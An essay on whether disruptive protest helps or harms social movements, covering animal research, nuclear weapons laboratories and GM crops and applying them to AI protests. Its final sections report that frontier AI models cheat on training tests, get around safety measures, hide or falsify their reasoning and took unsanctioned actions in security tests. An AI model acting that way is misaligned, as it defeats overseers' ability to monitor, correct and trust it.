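Scientists who marched against arson in Oxford and Los Angeles had good reason to hope that the attacks were reducing public support for the activists. Experiments and polls can test this. Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers choose at random who reads about which protest, but participants usually read one short report and answer within minutes. Polls record what people thought over decades of real protests, but it is hard to isolate the protests' effect without a comparable public that didn't experience them.

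### Experiments on extreme protest

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments with 3,399 participants. The researchers call a protest action extreme if people see it as harmful to others or highly disruptive. Participants read about a movement that had used either milder methods or more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, and then said how much they supported it. The movements included animal rights, Black Lives Matter, and campaigns against abortion and Donald Trump. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its methods were more extreme. The researchers preregistered three of the experiments, which left them less freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

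Feinberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people stop identifying with the protesters. In the last three experiments, they tested a longer chain in which observers judged the action immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less, and therefore supported it less. Participants' answers fitted this order. The chain is less certain than the main result because the researchers assigned the protests at random but only measured people's reactions. Someone who already disliked a movement for another reason might also call its tactics immoral.

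In five of the six experiments, participants who reacted badly to the protest also supported the movement's central cause less. Participants' politics and earlier views on the issue made little difference to how they reacted.

*Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an early version of the paper, reports that self-identified political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win popular support. Others may not be trying to win it. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) quotes the researchers as saying that people who think change is largely impossible may protest as "a form of self-expression or even catharsis". SHAC also didn't need public approval, because it only had to frighten banks.

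The dilemma in the title is that extreme protests can still attract attention and put pressure on institutions. The researchers suggest that a little-known movement might start with more extreme action and become more moderate later. That would be hard for a movement like SHAC's, because nobody could order its underground activists to stop. Even if they did stop, the public might still remember the firebombs.

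James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, objects that the experiments in *Feinberg et al., 2020* leave out the main advantage of disruption. Every participant reads about a protest, mild or extreme, while in real life far more people hear about the extreme one. Suppose, for illustration, that a march reaches 10,000 people and makes 5% of them more sympathetic, while a blockade reaches a million and makes 1% more sympathetic. The march wins over 500 people and the blockade 10,000. But if the blockade makes 1% of its audience less sympathetic, it loses 10,000 people, and the extra coverage increases the loss. Ozden's objection therefore holds only if the average viewer likes the cause slightly more after seeing the blockade, or if the movement's main problem is that too few people have heard of it.

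### How a radical group can help a moderate one

Two of the same researchers later found that extreme tactics can help a movement's moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical aims did not have this effect. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but participants saw it as more reasonable by comparison and identified with it more.

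The two results are compatible because the 2020 experiments measured support for the movement that had used the extreme tactics, while the 2022 experiments measured support for a separate group that had not. The same arson attack could therefore make the Animal Liberation Front less popular and an animal welfare society more popular.

This works only if the public can tell the two groups apart. That was easy in the experiments, which presented them side by side. It was much harder in Britain in 2004, when the public blamed the whole animal rights movement for one grave robbery. SHAC was also unlikely to benefit, because it published the targets that underground activists then attacked. An old welfare society with its own name and a long record of lawful lobbying had a better chance of looking moderate by comparison.

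Later tests have supported the idea less strongly. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed 485 people in Britain a fake newspaper article about a campaign against a university that was cutting its sustainable catering, and 455 people in the United States one about a campaign against fracking. Depending on the version, the protesters were all peaceful, all violent, or mostly peaceful with a violent group among them. In Britain, the violent group increased support for the peaceful protesters. In the United States, it mainly reduced support for the violent ones, and people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. The researchers measured support with statements such as "I would participate in a protest of PlanetVeg", a stricter test than approval. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) still described the evidence on radical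 flanks as mixed.

Some evidence also comes from a real protest. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and supported it more. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so some of these people may simply have been paying more attention to climate change in general. The blockade was nonviolent, so it is a better guide to Livermore than to the firebombings in California.

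### American opinion on animal testing

Every May since 2001, Gallup has polled Americans on whether medical testing on animals is morally acceptable or wrong. In 2001, 65% called it acceptable and 26% called it wrong. The two sides were tied at 48% in 2023 and at 47% in 2025, according to the anti-vivisection group NAVS's *Recent Gallup Poll Shows the Movement Towards Compassion Continues to Grow*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 45% called it acceptable in May 2026, the lowest figure so far.

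The latest fall means little by itself. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults, which gives a margin of error of four percentage points. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* shows that Americans were also stricter than usual that spring about several unrelated things, including birth control and gambling. The long decline is much harder to dismiss, because a general turn towards strictness can't explain it. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* shows that Americans have become more accepting of most of the behaviours in the poll over the past 25 years, even as they became less accepting of animal testing.

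More Americans called animal testing wrong in 2025 than in 2001, but the data don't show why. Rise for Animals, a campaign group, takes the credit: "Our work is changing hearts and minds—the data prove it." The share had already reached 44% by 2017, according to Physicians Committee's *Medical Testing on Animals ‘Morally Wrong’ Say 44% of Americans* (2017), and about six-sevenths of the rise between 2001 and 2025 had happened by then. The years from 2001 to 2017 included the worst attacks on Californian scientists, the counter-march at UCLA in 2009, and several much quieter years.

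Opinion moved towards the activists' view despite the firebombs, but nobody knows whether it would have moved faster without them. Gallup said in 2017 that young adults were driving the change. If so, much of it may have come from people who grew up with different ideas about animals, many of whom would have been children when the firebombs went off.

The wording of the question also has a large effect on the answers. *Most Americans Support Vet-Supervised Animal Research* (Ipsos, July 2026) reported that 25% of Americans thought biomedical research on animals was never acceptable, while 56% supported it for severe illnesses such as cancer. A group that defends animal research commissioned the poll. People who tell Gallup that animal testing is wrong may still want a cancer drug tested on mice, so the Gallup figures don't show that half the country wants a ban.

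### British opinion during and after SHAC

The British pollster Ipsos MORI and its predecessor asked about animal research throughout SHAC's campaign, interviewing about 1,000 people face to face each time. The figures up to 2012 come from Ipsos MORI's *Views on the use of animals in scientific research* (2012), and the later ones come from its *Public attitudes to animal research in 2018* (2018).

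| Year | Can accept animal research for medical purposes | Want the government to ban all animal research |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 75% | 21% |
| 2006 | 76% | 17% |
| 2010 | 76% | 17% |
| 2012 | 66% | 21% |
| 2014 (new wording) | 68% | 23% |
| 2016 | 65% | 26% |
| 2018 | 65% | 27% |

Support for a ban had been 26% in 1999, the year SHAC began, according to Faunalytics' *Views On Animal Experimentation*, so it fell by about a third while SHAC was at its most active. Over roughly the same period, the share of people Ipsos MORI calls "unconditional acceptors" rose from 45% in 2002 to 60% in 2010. These people say that animal experiments do not bother them, or that they accept such experiments for any type of research where there is no alternative. Opinion then shifted back, and by 2018 support for a ban was roughly at its 1999 level.

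American opinion was moving towards the activists in the 2000s, even though activists there were also attacking scientists' homes. That makes it harder to believe that the British trend was a backlash against militants that faded once the police had broken up their campaign, although it looks like one. A backlash might have been stronger in Britain, where SHAC was much more prominent, but the American trend would still need a different explanation.

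Another possible cause is growing public trust. The share of Britons who said they lacked trust in the regulation of animal experiments fell from 64% in 1999 to 30% by 2010. People who believe that inspectors prevent cruelty have less reason to want a ban, whatever they think of SHAC. Turning against the activists could also have made people more willing to trust the authorities.

The sharp fall in acceptance between December 2010 and April 2012 probably had little to do with laboratory protests. Over the same period, the share of people who agreed that science makes a good contribution to society fell from 87% to 76%, and trust in the inspectors of animal laboratories fell from 66% to 54%. Either people had become more negative about science in general, or the pollsters had happened to reach a more sceptical group.

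There is also little evidence in the figures that scientists' own campaigns won public support. Support for a ban was 17% both in 2006, the year Pro-Test first marched, and in 2010. Universities and companies launched their openness agreement in May 2014, two months after that year's survey. Four years later, the share of the public who described animal research organisations as secretive had fallen only from 44% to 41%, and support for a ban had risen by four points. It might have risen further without the agreement, but most people probably never saw the films and statistics that laboratories published.

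A national poll every year or two can't separate these causes. To do that, pollsters would have had to interview the same people repeatedly and record which protests they had heard about, or compare Oxford with similar cities that had no protests. The British survey stopped after 2018, but the UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) promised to restart it in 2026 and repeat it every two years.

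Even the level of support depends on the question. Kiefer's *Americans, Britons at Odds on Animal Testing* reports that when Gallup asked Britons in spring 2003 whether medical testing on animals was morally acceptable, most called it wrong. A year earlier, 75% had told the other pollsters that they could accept animal experiments for medical research. Many people evidently thought the experiments were wrong but tolerated them because they might lead to a cure.

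### Which protests the public accepts

Ipsos MORI also asked Britons what an animal rights organisation could acceptably do. In 2018 they answered as follows:

| Action | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Hand out leaflets | 81% |
| Demonstrate outside a research laboratory | 64% |
| Run an online campaign against people involved in animal research | 42% |
| Demonstrate outside companies that supply services to laboratories | 36% |
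| Secretly film inside a laboratory | 34% |
| Occupy a laboratory illegally | 9% |
| Demonstrate outside the homes of laboratory staff | 8% |
| Block roads illegally | 5% |
| Destroy or damage property | 2% |

Public approval is a poor guide to which methods worked. Only a third of people approved of secret filming, although undercover exposés led to prosecutions and new laws. Most people did not object to demonstrations outside laboratories, but these rarely changed what happened inside. The eightfold difference in responses to protests at laboratories and at researchers' homes suggests that people object more to the intrusion on a family than to the protest itself.

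During SHAC's campaign the public also became less tolerant of lawful protest, perhaps because people associated peaceful pickets with the threats. The share who accepted demonstrations outside laboratories fell from 58% in 2002 to 47% in 2007, and the share who accepted leaflets fell from 91% to 83%. Support for a total ban, the activists' most radical demand, fell less over the same period, from 21% to 18%, which is within the margin of error. By 2018 support for a ban had risen to 27%, but approval of violence, arson and damage to property never rose above 4%.

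### The freeze and the blockaders

Opponents of nuclear weapons had a much more popular demand. In the early 1980s, polls generally found that about seven in ten Americans favoured a nuclear freeze if the Soviet Union joined in. But most people opposed it when pollsters added that a freeze might leave the Soviet Union stronger or that one side could cheat undetected, both points that the Reagan administration kept raising.

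In September 1982 Wisconsin voters approved a nuclear weapons freeze by about three to one. Nine more states voted on it in November, and all except Arizona approved it. Roughly 60% of the Americans who voted on the question that autumn were in favour. The votes were not binding on the federal government, but they helped put the freeze on Congress's agenda.

Californians passed Proposition 12 less than five months after police arrested more than 1,300 people at the gates of Livermore. The measure asked the state to urge the federal government to propose a nuclear freeze that both sides could verify. It won about 52% of the vote, the narrowest of the eight victories in November. The blockade might have put some voters off, but California was also Reagan's home state and had a huge defence industry, and officials from his administration campaigned there against the measure. We can't tell from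 one close vote how much each of these affected the result.

The blockaders can't take credit for the victory either. Voters in part of western Massachusetts had already approved a nuclear freeze in November 1980, almost a year before the Livermore Action Group formed. Harold Willens, a wealthy Los Angeles businessman, led the California campaign, and its supporters gathered signatures and bought advertisements. They could easily have reached voters who had never heard of Livermore.

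Proposition 12 also covered only one of the Livermore group's aims, a verifiable freeze. Voters weren't asked whether the laboratory should stop designing weapons, or whether people should sit in front of its employees' cars. Someone could vote for the freeze and still think that the blockaders belonged in jail, just as a Briton in 2018 could want to ban animal experiments and have no sympathy for anyone who set fire to a laboratory. Protesters can therefore draw attention to an issue, and opinion on it can move their way, even while most people dislike what they did. They can't count on this, since in five of the six experiments dislike of the protesters spread to their cause.

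## Does it matter whether protesters call research wrong or dangerous?

Protesters at a laboratory have to accuse it of something, and the accusation affects what they can reasonably ask for and how the laboratory is likely to respond. Voters could back the nuclear freeze without giving a reason, so the votes of those who thought the bomb immoral counted the same as the votes of those who feared an accidental war.

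### Two arguments and the replies to them

In the moral-objection frame, research is wrong in itself, however safely scientists do it. The best-known argument of this kind about animals comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) helped to start the modern American animal rights movement. Singer argues, as *Becoming an Animal Rights Activist* (Pallotta, 2005) explains, that any being that can suffer has interests, and that equal suffering deserves equal weight, whoever feels it. He says an animal's lower intelligence is no reason to discount its pain, because nobody thinks a clever person may exploit a less clever one. He considers it a prejudice to care less about a monkey's pain only because it is a monkey, and he calls this prejudice speciesism and compares it to racism.

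Singer judges actions by their consequences, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify hurting a monkey in an experiment, if it would also justify hurting a human with similar mental abilities. The American philosopher Tom Regan went further and argued that animals have rights which no benefit to others can override. On that view, the only acceptable remedy is abolition. Pallotta notes that people sometimes sum up the disagreement between abolitionists and reformers as "empty cages" versus "bigger cages".

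The moral case against weapons laboratories is similar. Killing the people of a city is wrong, so threatening to kill them is also wrong, and a warhead designer helps make that threat. The designer should therefore stop, even if no warhead ever goes off by accident.

Animal researchers usually reply that the benefits to patients justify their work, and weapons designers reply that deterrence has prevented wars. These arguments may persuade someone who agrees with Singer but can't persuade someone who agrees with Regan, so the conversation often ends there.

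Protesters who use the risk frame argue that the research could cause serious harm, and that precautions would reduce that harm by enough to be worth their cost. Suppose a laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that would do £10 billion of damage. The expected loss is £10 million a year. A filter that halves the chance of a leak saves an average of £5 million a year, so it is worth buying for £4 million a year. But if the laboratory's work is worth £50 million a year, the risk does not justify closing it.

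The laboratory will probably reply that the risk is small and that it already manages it. If the true chance of a leak is one in 100,000, the filter saves only £50,000 a year and is a waste of money. The two sides are then arguing about the chance of a leak, which the laboratory's staff usually know most about. Protesters can respond by demanding proof of safety before the work goes ahead, so that the laboratory loses the argument if nobody knows what the chance is.

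A risk argument can also support a demand for abolition. If the possible harm is human extinction and no known safeguard would prevent it, hardly any benefit could justify the work. Many AI protesters who want development to stop argue this way. Their demand is as absolute as Regan's, but a reliable safeguard would give them a reason to drop it. Regan's objection to animal research would remain even with better anaesthetics.

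### What brings people to a protest

Jasper and Poulsen, the sociologists who had compared three campaigns against animal experiments in New York, also studied how people join movements. Their paper *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995) uses surveys and interviews to compare animal rights demonstrators with people who had protested against the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. Earlier research had mostly found that people join protests through friends or through organisations they already belong to. This was largely true of the anti-nuclear protesters, but the animal rights demonstrators more often said that something they had read or seen had drawn them in, and many had not known any activists beforehand.

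Jasper and Poulsen attribute much of the difference to moral shocks. An animal rights group could print a photograph of a wounded monkey and name the person responsible. Radiation is invisible, and a reactor that hasn't failed offers little to photograph. The anti-nuclear movement also had less need to recruit strangers, because it could draw on environmental, feminist and peace groups whose members already knew one another. With only two movements to compare, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the pictures and how much from the existing groups. The study also surveyed only people who had joined, so it can't show how many others saw the same photographs and did nothing.

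A later survey supports the theory's claim that the movement recruits strangers better than its claim that shock draws them in. Lowe and Ginsberg (2002), in *Animal Rights as a Post-Citizenship Movement*, questioned 105 people at a large animal rights conference. Only 9% said that friends or family had brought them into the movement later in life, which fits the first claim. But 58% said they had moved towards it gradually because of things they read or saw, and only about a quarter described a sudden conversion, so "shock" may be the wrong word for most of them. Only 28% named animal experiments among their top three reasons for getting involved, while 64% named a compassionate vegetarian or vegan diet.

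Passy and Monsch suggest in *Do Social Networks Really Matter in Contentious Politics?* (2012) that personal ties matter more in dangerous campaigns, such as the civil rights movement, than in less demanding ones. They put animal rights among the less demanding, but some of its activists take serious risks. In *Earthling ties and moral cries*, Koop-Monteiro used more than 800 surveys and 42 interviews with animal rights activists to show that those with ties to members of direct-action groups were more likely to block traffic, occupy buildings or break into laboratories. A photograph may be enough to bring a stranger to a lawful march, but people facing arrest usually want someone they know beside them, as protesters in the affinity groups at Livermore understood.

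People can be shocked by images of animal suffering without accepting the moral objection to using animals. Wrenn (2013), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, argues that the effect of such images depends on what viewers already believe. Most people think it is acceptable to use animals if we treat them kindly, so they may see a picture of a suffering animal as a reason to treat animals better. After the exposés of the early 1980s, for example, Congress required better care for laboratory animals, although PETA wanted to end their use.

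Arguments about danger can also shock people after an accident. Adrianne Aron, a psychologist in Berkeley, wrote that the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 had forced her to face a fear of radiation she had not acknowledged before. She then went to Livermore to find out how its scientists assessed the danger.

### Earthquakes and plutonium at Livermore

The campaigners at Livermore argued both that the laboratory's work was wrong and that it was dangerous, sometimes at the same event. In the spring of 1979 the Conversion Project and Friends of the Earth staged a large public hearing on the laboratory's draft environmental impact statement. Science for the People lists testimony on the risk of earthquakes and on the poor methods used to test for plutonium leaks. John Gofman, who had once directed the laboratory's own biomedical division, spoke about genetic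 damage. Daniel Ellsberg's subject was how governments use nuclear weapons to threaten one another, which they could still do if the laboratory were made safe. The Conversion Project was also trying to win over environmentalists, who had at first been unwilling to touch the "hot potato" of national defence and found leaking plutonium a much easier subject.

The laboratory answered that the risk was small. In *Earth Day at Livermore is Like Brotherhood Week at Auschwitz*, Aron (1981) describes asking a scientist at a laboratory exhibition why the exhibition did not mention plutonium. The scientist said it was "just an alpha emitter; you can stop it with a piece of paper". Paper and skin do stop alpha radiation, but Aron knew that a speck of plutonium in the lung can cause cancer. A year earlier, California's health department had found that laboratory employees got malignant melanoma, a dangerous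 skin cancer, five times as often as people living nearby. The manager of the plutonium facility told Aron that the cause was probably something like fluorescent lighting.

Aron's title shows how little she wanted to be fair to the laboratory, but she was right that its reassurances were weak. Officials argued that scientists would not expose themselves and their families to a real danger, but this shows only that the scientists believed they were safe. Aron's suspicion that plutonium caused the melanomas was also far from proved, and later researchers disagreed about whether anything at work had caused them.

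The risk argument nevertheless produced more procedural results than the moral one, because environmental law gave it a formal hearing. Tri-Valley CAREs made good use of this. Its co-founder Marylia Kelley believes it would be immoral for anyone ever to use nuclear weapons, but the group's full name, Tri-Valley Communities Against a Radioactive Environment, refers to contamination rather than morality. Its first members included a computer scientist from Sandia and a retired Livermore employee. They might have been less willing to join if the name had described their work as immoral.

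Kelley told Physics Today how environmental review had affected experiments at the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser. Officials had said early on that the facility would not use plutonium. In 2005 an environmental study allowed plutonium experiments with an extra containment vessel, but researchers could not get the vessel to work. She said they stayed within the terms of the study by using smaller samples and a different isotope. A laboratory spokesperson replied that the facility's built-in shielding contained the debris.

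If Kelley's account is right, a document about contamination changed how scientists did an experiment, which the blockades never did. But the experiment still went ahead. Similarly, in 2012 the government finished moving most of Livermore's plutonium to other sites, mainly to save money on security, and the laboratory kept designing warheads. Even complete success on safety would not have addressed Kelley's moral objection.

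### How Europe restricted modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified crops won much more by arguing that the crops were risky. In the mid-1980s, few Europeans had heard of the technology. By the end of the 1990s, the European Union had stopped approving new modified crops, although nobody had shown that the existing ones had harmed anyone.

Public opinion turned against modified crops quickly after several events that had little or nothing to do with the crops' safety. In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of saying that beef was safe, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef infected with "mad cow disease". The first modified soya arrived from America that year. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers began to write more about modified food and stress its dangers. Between 1996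 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The beef scandal was probably the most important event, because it made people doubt the officials who now said modified food was safe.

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups then put pressure on supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would stop using genetically modified ingredients, and most of the big British chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Supermarkets had little reason to resist, because modified soya saved them only a little money and gave shoppers no benefit they could taste, while competitors could advertise food without it. Huntingdon's banks also had little reason to resist SHAC, but supermarkets mainly feared losing customers.

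Political allies turned this mood into policy. Several European countries had banned particular modified crops in 1997, before most supermarkets acted, so the retailers strengthened an existing trend. Green parties were also entering national governments. Approving a new crop required the support of a large majority of EU members, so a few governments could block it. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing modified ingredients. The EU approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. The voting rules were probably decisive, because the same public anger would have achieved much less if a single agency had decided.

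Some activists also destroyed crops, as others later threatened to do at Rothamsted. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The sabotage made trials more expensive, but companies also had less reason to test crops they might never be allowed to sell.

The restrictions have lasted. In 2018 European farmers grew only about 100,000 hectares of genetically modified crops, compared with more than 70 million hectares in the United States. But Europe still imports large quantities of modified soya for animal feed. Most scientists think the approved crops are as safe as ordinary ones, so the campaigners won without being right, at least so far, about the main danger they warned of.

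In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that several of the national bans on genetically modified crops had no proper basis in a risk assessment. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that countries could ban growing the crops for other reasons, such as land use or public policy, and most of them did. Risk had evidently never been their only objection. Many Europeans thought the crops unnatural or disliked the power of companies such as the American seed producer Monsanto. These objections had given politicians a motive to restrict the crops, which they justified legally by citing risk.

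### Charlie Harrison's advice to AI protesters

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in several AI protests, studied the European campaign against genetically modified crops to see whether protests could help bring about an American pause in AI development. Harrison surveyed six historians of the campaign and concluded that small protests could succeed, since those against modified crops had attracted wide coverage without huge crowds. Harrison considered the greatest obstacle to be that AI protesters had no allies in power who supported a pause. Harrison also thought that public opinion might shift after a dramatic event, and that a strike by AI safety researchers might be enough, without a disaster.

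Harrison advised protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice. A slogan such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" describes a danger without blaming anyone for it. Opponents of genetically modified crops made Monsanto their villain and called it "Monsatan". AI protesters could condemn chief executives who warn of extinction but keep building, or who decide for all of humanity without asking. Jasper and Poulsen's work supports this advice, since strangers are more likely to join when they can see who is doing wrong. Their work may also explain why the July 2026 march drew so heavily on AI safety circles, where many people presumably knew one another.

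Harrison recognised that this advice carries a risk. AI protesters have sympathisers inside the companies, and harsher accusations could drive them away. Opponents of modified crops did not face this risk because they had no sympathisers inside Monsanto.

The comparison with crops is weaker when it comes to customers. A supermarket could easily replace modified soya with ordinary soya, but a company that relies on an AI model to write its software would find it hard to give up AI. Harrison doubted that boycotts would stop development, partly because AI companies were not working for short-term profit. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Europe could also keep modified crops out of its fields without other countries' help, but a pause in AI development there would not protect Europeans from a dangerous system built in California.

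### Which argument divides a laboratory?

Most calls to pause AI development argue that it is dangerous. Employees of AI companies can agree and still oppose a pause. An engineer may accept that AI could kill everyone, for example, but conclude that careful people should build it before careless ones do. Most of the employees who signed the July 2026 petition for a way to slow AI development presumably kept working at their companies. Protesters should therefore be careful about treating agreement as progress. If the engineer's reasoning is common, fear of AI may even lead people to join the companies.

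Other protesters make moral objections that would remain even if tests showed a model to be perfectly safe. Illustrators complain that companies trained AI models on their drawings without permission, and trade unionists object to companies replacing workers with AI. The companies would probably reply that cheaper goods and better medicines justify the losses, which is much the same answer that animal researchers give.

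Some people also argue that no company has the right to build a system that might replace humanity unless the public consents. They combine the two frames by calling the research wrong because a few people are imposing its danger on everyone else. Even if a company showed that the risk was small, it would still have to explain who had agreed to take it.

The evidence is mixed on whether arguments about risk divide a laboratory's staff and moral arguments unite them. Animal researchers developed a siege mentality when activists called them torturers, while some Livermore employees helped a watchdog group even though they did not want to abolish nuclear weapons. But when Aron asked about plutonium, the staff she met all played down the danger, and the Catholic bishops' moral criticism drew Livermore scientists into years of serious discussion.

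The best counterexample comes from Google, a leading AI developer, where a moral objection divided the staff and changed what the company did, at least for a time. In 2018 employees learned that Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to identify people and objects in drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. More than 3,000 of them signed an open letter against it. They objected mainly to Google taking part in war, not to the risk that the software might malfunction. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract, and it soon published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

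Whether an argument is about morality or risk seems to matter less than what employees would have to give up if they agreed with it. A Google engineer could condemn one contract and keep both the job and a good opinion of it. The bishops' conditional verdict likewise let Catholic weapons designers join the debate without first calling their careers a sin. An animal researcher who accepted Regan's argument would have to regard years of work as seriously wrong, and the manager of a plutonium facility who accepted Aron's would have to admit to endangering colleagues. The Google employees were also insiders, which made it harder for the company to dismiss them as ignorant or hostile. An outside protester who wants to divide an AI company would probably do better to condemn a particular contract or practice than to tell its staff that no decent person could work there.

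## How far do these precedents carry over to AI labs?

Anyone who protests outside an AI company today has an advantage that nobody had at the gates of Livermore: some of the people inside have already said publicly that their work might kill everyone. Other differences make the protesters' task harder. Seven features of a laboratory are likely to matter most:

| Feature | Weapons laboratories | Animal research laboratories | Frontier AI labs | Prediction for AI protests |
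|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and funder | The government | Universities with public grants; private companies | Companies with private or public shareholders | Congress can't stop the work by cutting a budget (firm) |
| Ease of leaving | Low, because classified work can't go on a résumé | Low after years of specialising, higher for students | High, because rivals and safety groups want the same skills | More resignations, each doing the lab little damage (fairly firm) |
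| Secrecy | State secrets | Closed buildings, but activists got in as helpers | Trade secrets, but much reaches the press | Exposés will come from employees, not infiltrators (fairly firm) |
| Do staff share the protesters' fear? | Few did | Few, though some had misgivings | Many do | Less hostility to protesters, but no mass departure (fairly firm) |
| Customers and investors | One customer, the government | Drug companies, banks and public funders | Millions of users, large businesses and the stock market | Scaring off financiers won't close a lab (firm) |
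| Would a rival continue? | Yes, the Soviet Union | Yes, sometimes abroad | Yes, other companies and China | No lab will stop alone for long (fairly firm) |
| Visible harm | Pictures of Hiroshima, none from the laboratory | Photographs of injured animals | Break-ins by AI agents, which leave little to photograph | Accidents will move opinion more than marches (tentative) |

### Owners, customers and secrets

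Congress stopped American nuclear tests in 1992 by putting conditions on their funding. It doesn't fund the training of frontier models, so it would have to ban the training itself to stop it.

Investors are also a harder target than they were for SHAC. Huntingdon's banks earned little by keeping it as a customer. Before Anthropic's share offering, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the company might be valued at nearly $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. A bank that dropped either company would give up a very valuable client that its competitors would gladly take.

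Campaigns against companies tend to work when the company loses little by giving in. Animal welfare groups have persuaded many food companies to buy cage-free eggs, which means paying somewhat more for one ingredient. An AI company that stopped training models might never catch up with its competitors, so it couldn't put a limit on its losses. A narrower demand, such as a warning label or an outside audit, would be much more like asking a food company to buy cage-free eggs.

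Shareholders could still become limited allies. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. An investor who expects an accident to be expensive has reason to want more caution. But that investor would also lose money in a long pause, so shareholder pressure probably favours better safeguards over stopping.

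Secrecy is weaker at AI companies than at Livermore. In August Anthropic published a report on "Model 2", which its staff used heavily but which it had no plans to release, according to Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company still decides which tests outsiders see. But an AI researcher who talks to a reporter about unfinished work mainly risks being fired, while a warhead designer could have gone to prison, so protesters have less need to send someone in undercover, like Alex Pacheco.

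### What the public can see

AI protesters have nothing like the photographs from Silver Spring, because a program that breaks into another company's computers leaves behind only log files. Demonstrators therefore needed costumes when they walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, on 14 August with balloons and a song, "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". They wore hot pink "AI agent" vests, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*.

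*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that 52% of Americans were worried about AI. But people can worry about AI, or want it regulated, as many Britons do, without supporting a pause. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause in building human-level AI was "broadly popular with the US public", but he was describing his own group's demand. The nuclear freeze was also popular, but support fell when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might gain from it. Support for an AI pause would probably fall in a similar way if pollsters mentioned China.

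### Employees who are afraid of their own models

The largest difference is in what the staff believe. The weapons designers Gusterson interviewed were confident that nobody would ever use their bombs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that researchers had found it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control the models in tests.

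Two problems particularly worried insiders at AI companies. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Researchers also used to catch bad behaviour by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model wrote before acting, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. Some insiders thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

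Anonymous sources who choose to talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the report can't show how common these fears are. Public statements under people's own names are better evidence that the fears are sincere. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

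More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers, eventually signed the July letter, Nolan reported. They were a minority of the workforce, and they asked for less than many protesters do. They wanted government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Livermore's director would be very unlikely to endorse a similar petition for the means to halt weapons design.

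Fear also varies between companies. Coxon, who had worked at both, said that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but wanted to build advanced AI first because they expected no rival to be as responsible.

That belief makes protesters' warnings less persuasive, somewhat as belief in deterrence did at Livermore, because a speech about extinction only seems to confirm it. Evidence that the company is no more careful than its rivals might be more persuasive.

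### Did protest have any part in this?

Protests probably played a small part at most in the alarm among AI lab staff. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that insiders were already resigning and giving public warnings in February 2026. The first Stop the AI Race march came a month later. Earlier pickets and hunger strikes could still have had an influence, but a source told Axios, for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the break-in at Hugging Face had begun a broader shift in thinking at the labs. The same article says that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during security tests. Nolan also links the alarm among staff to such incidents and doesn't mention protests.

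The July letter came out 17 days after the march past three of the labs. The marchers and the employees both wanted a way for companies to slow down together, so one group might have borrowed the idea from the other. Or both could equally have got it from AI safety circles, where people had discussed coordinated pauses for years.

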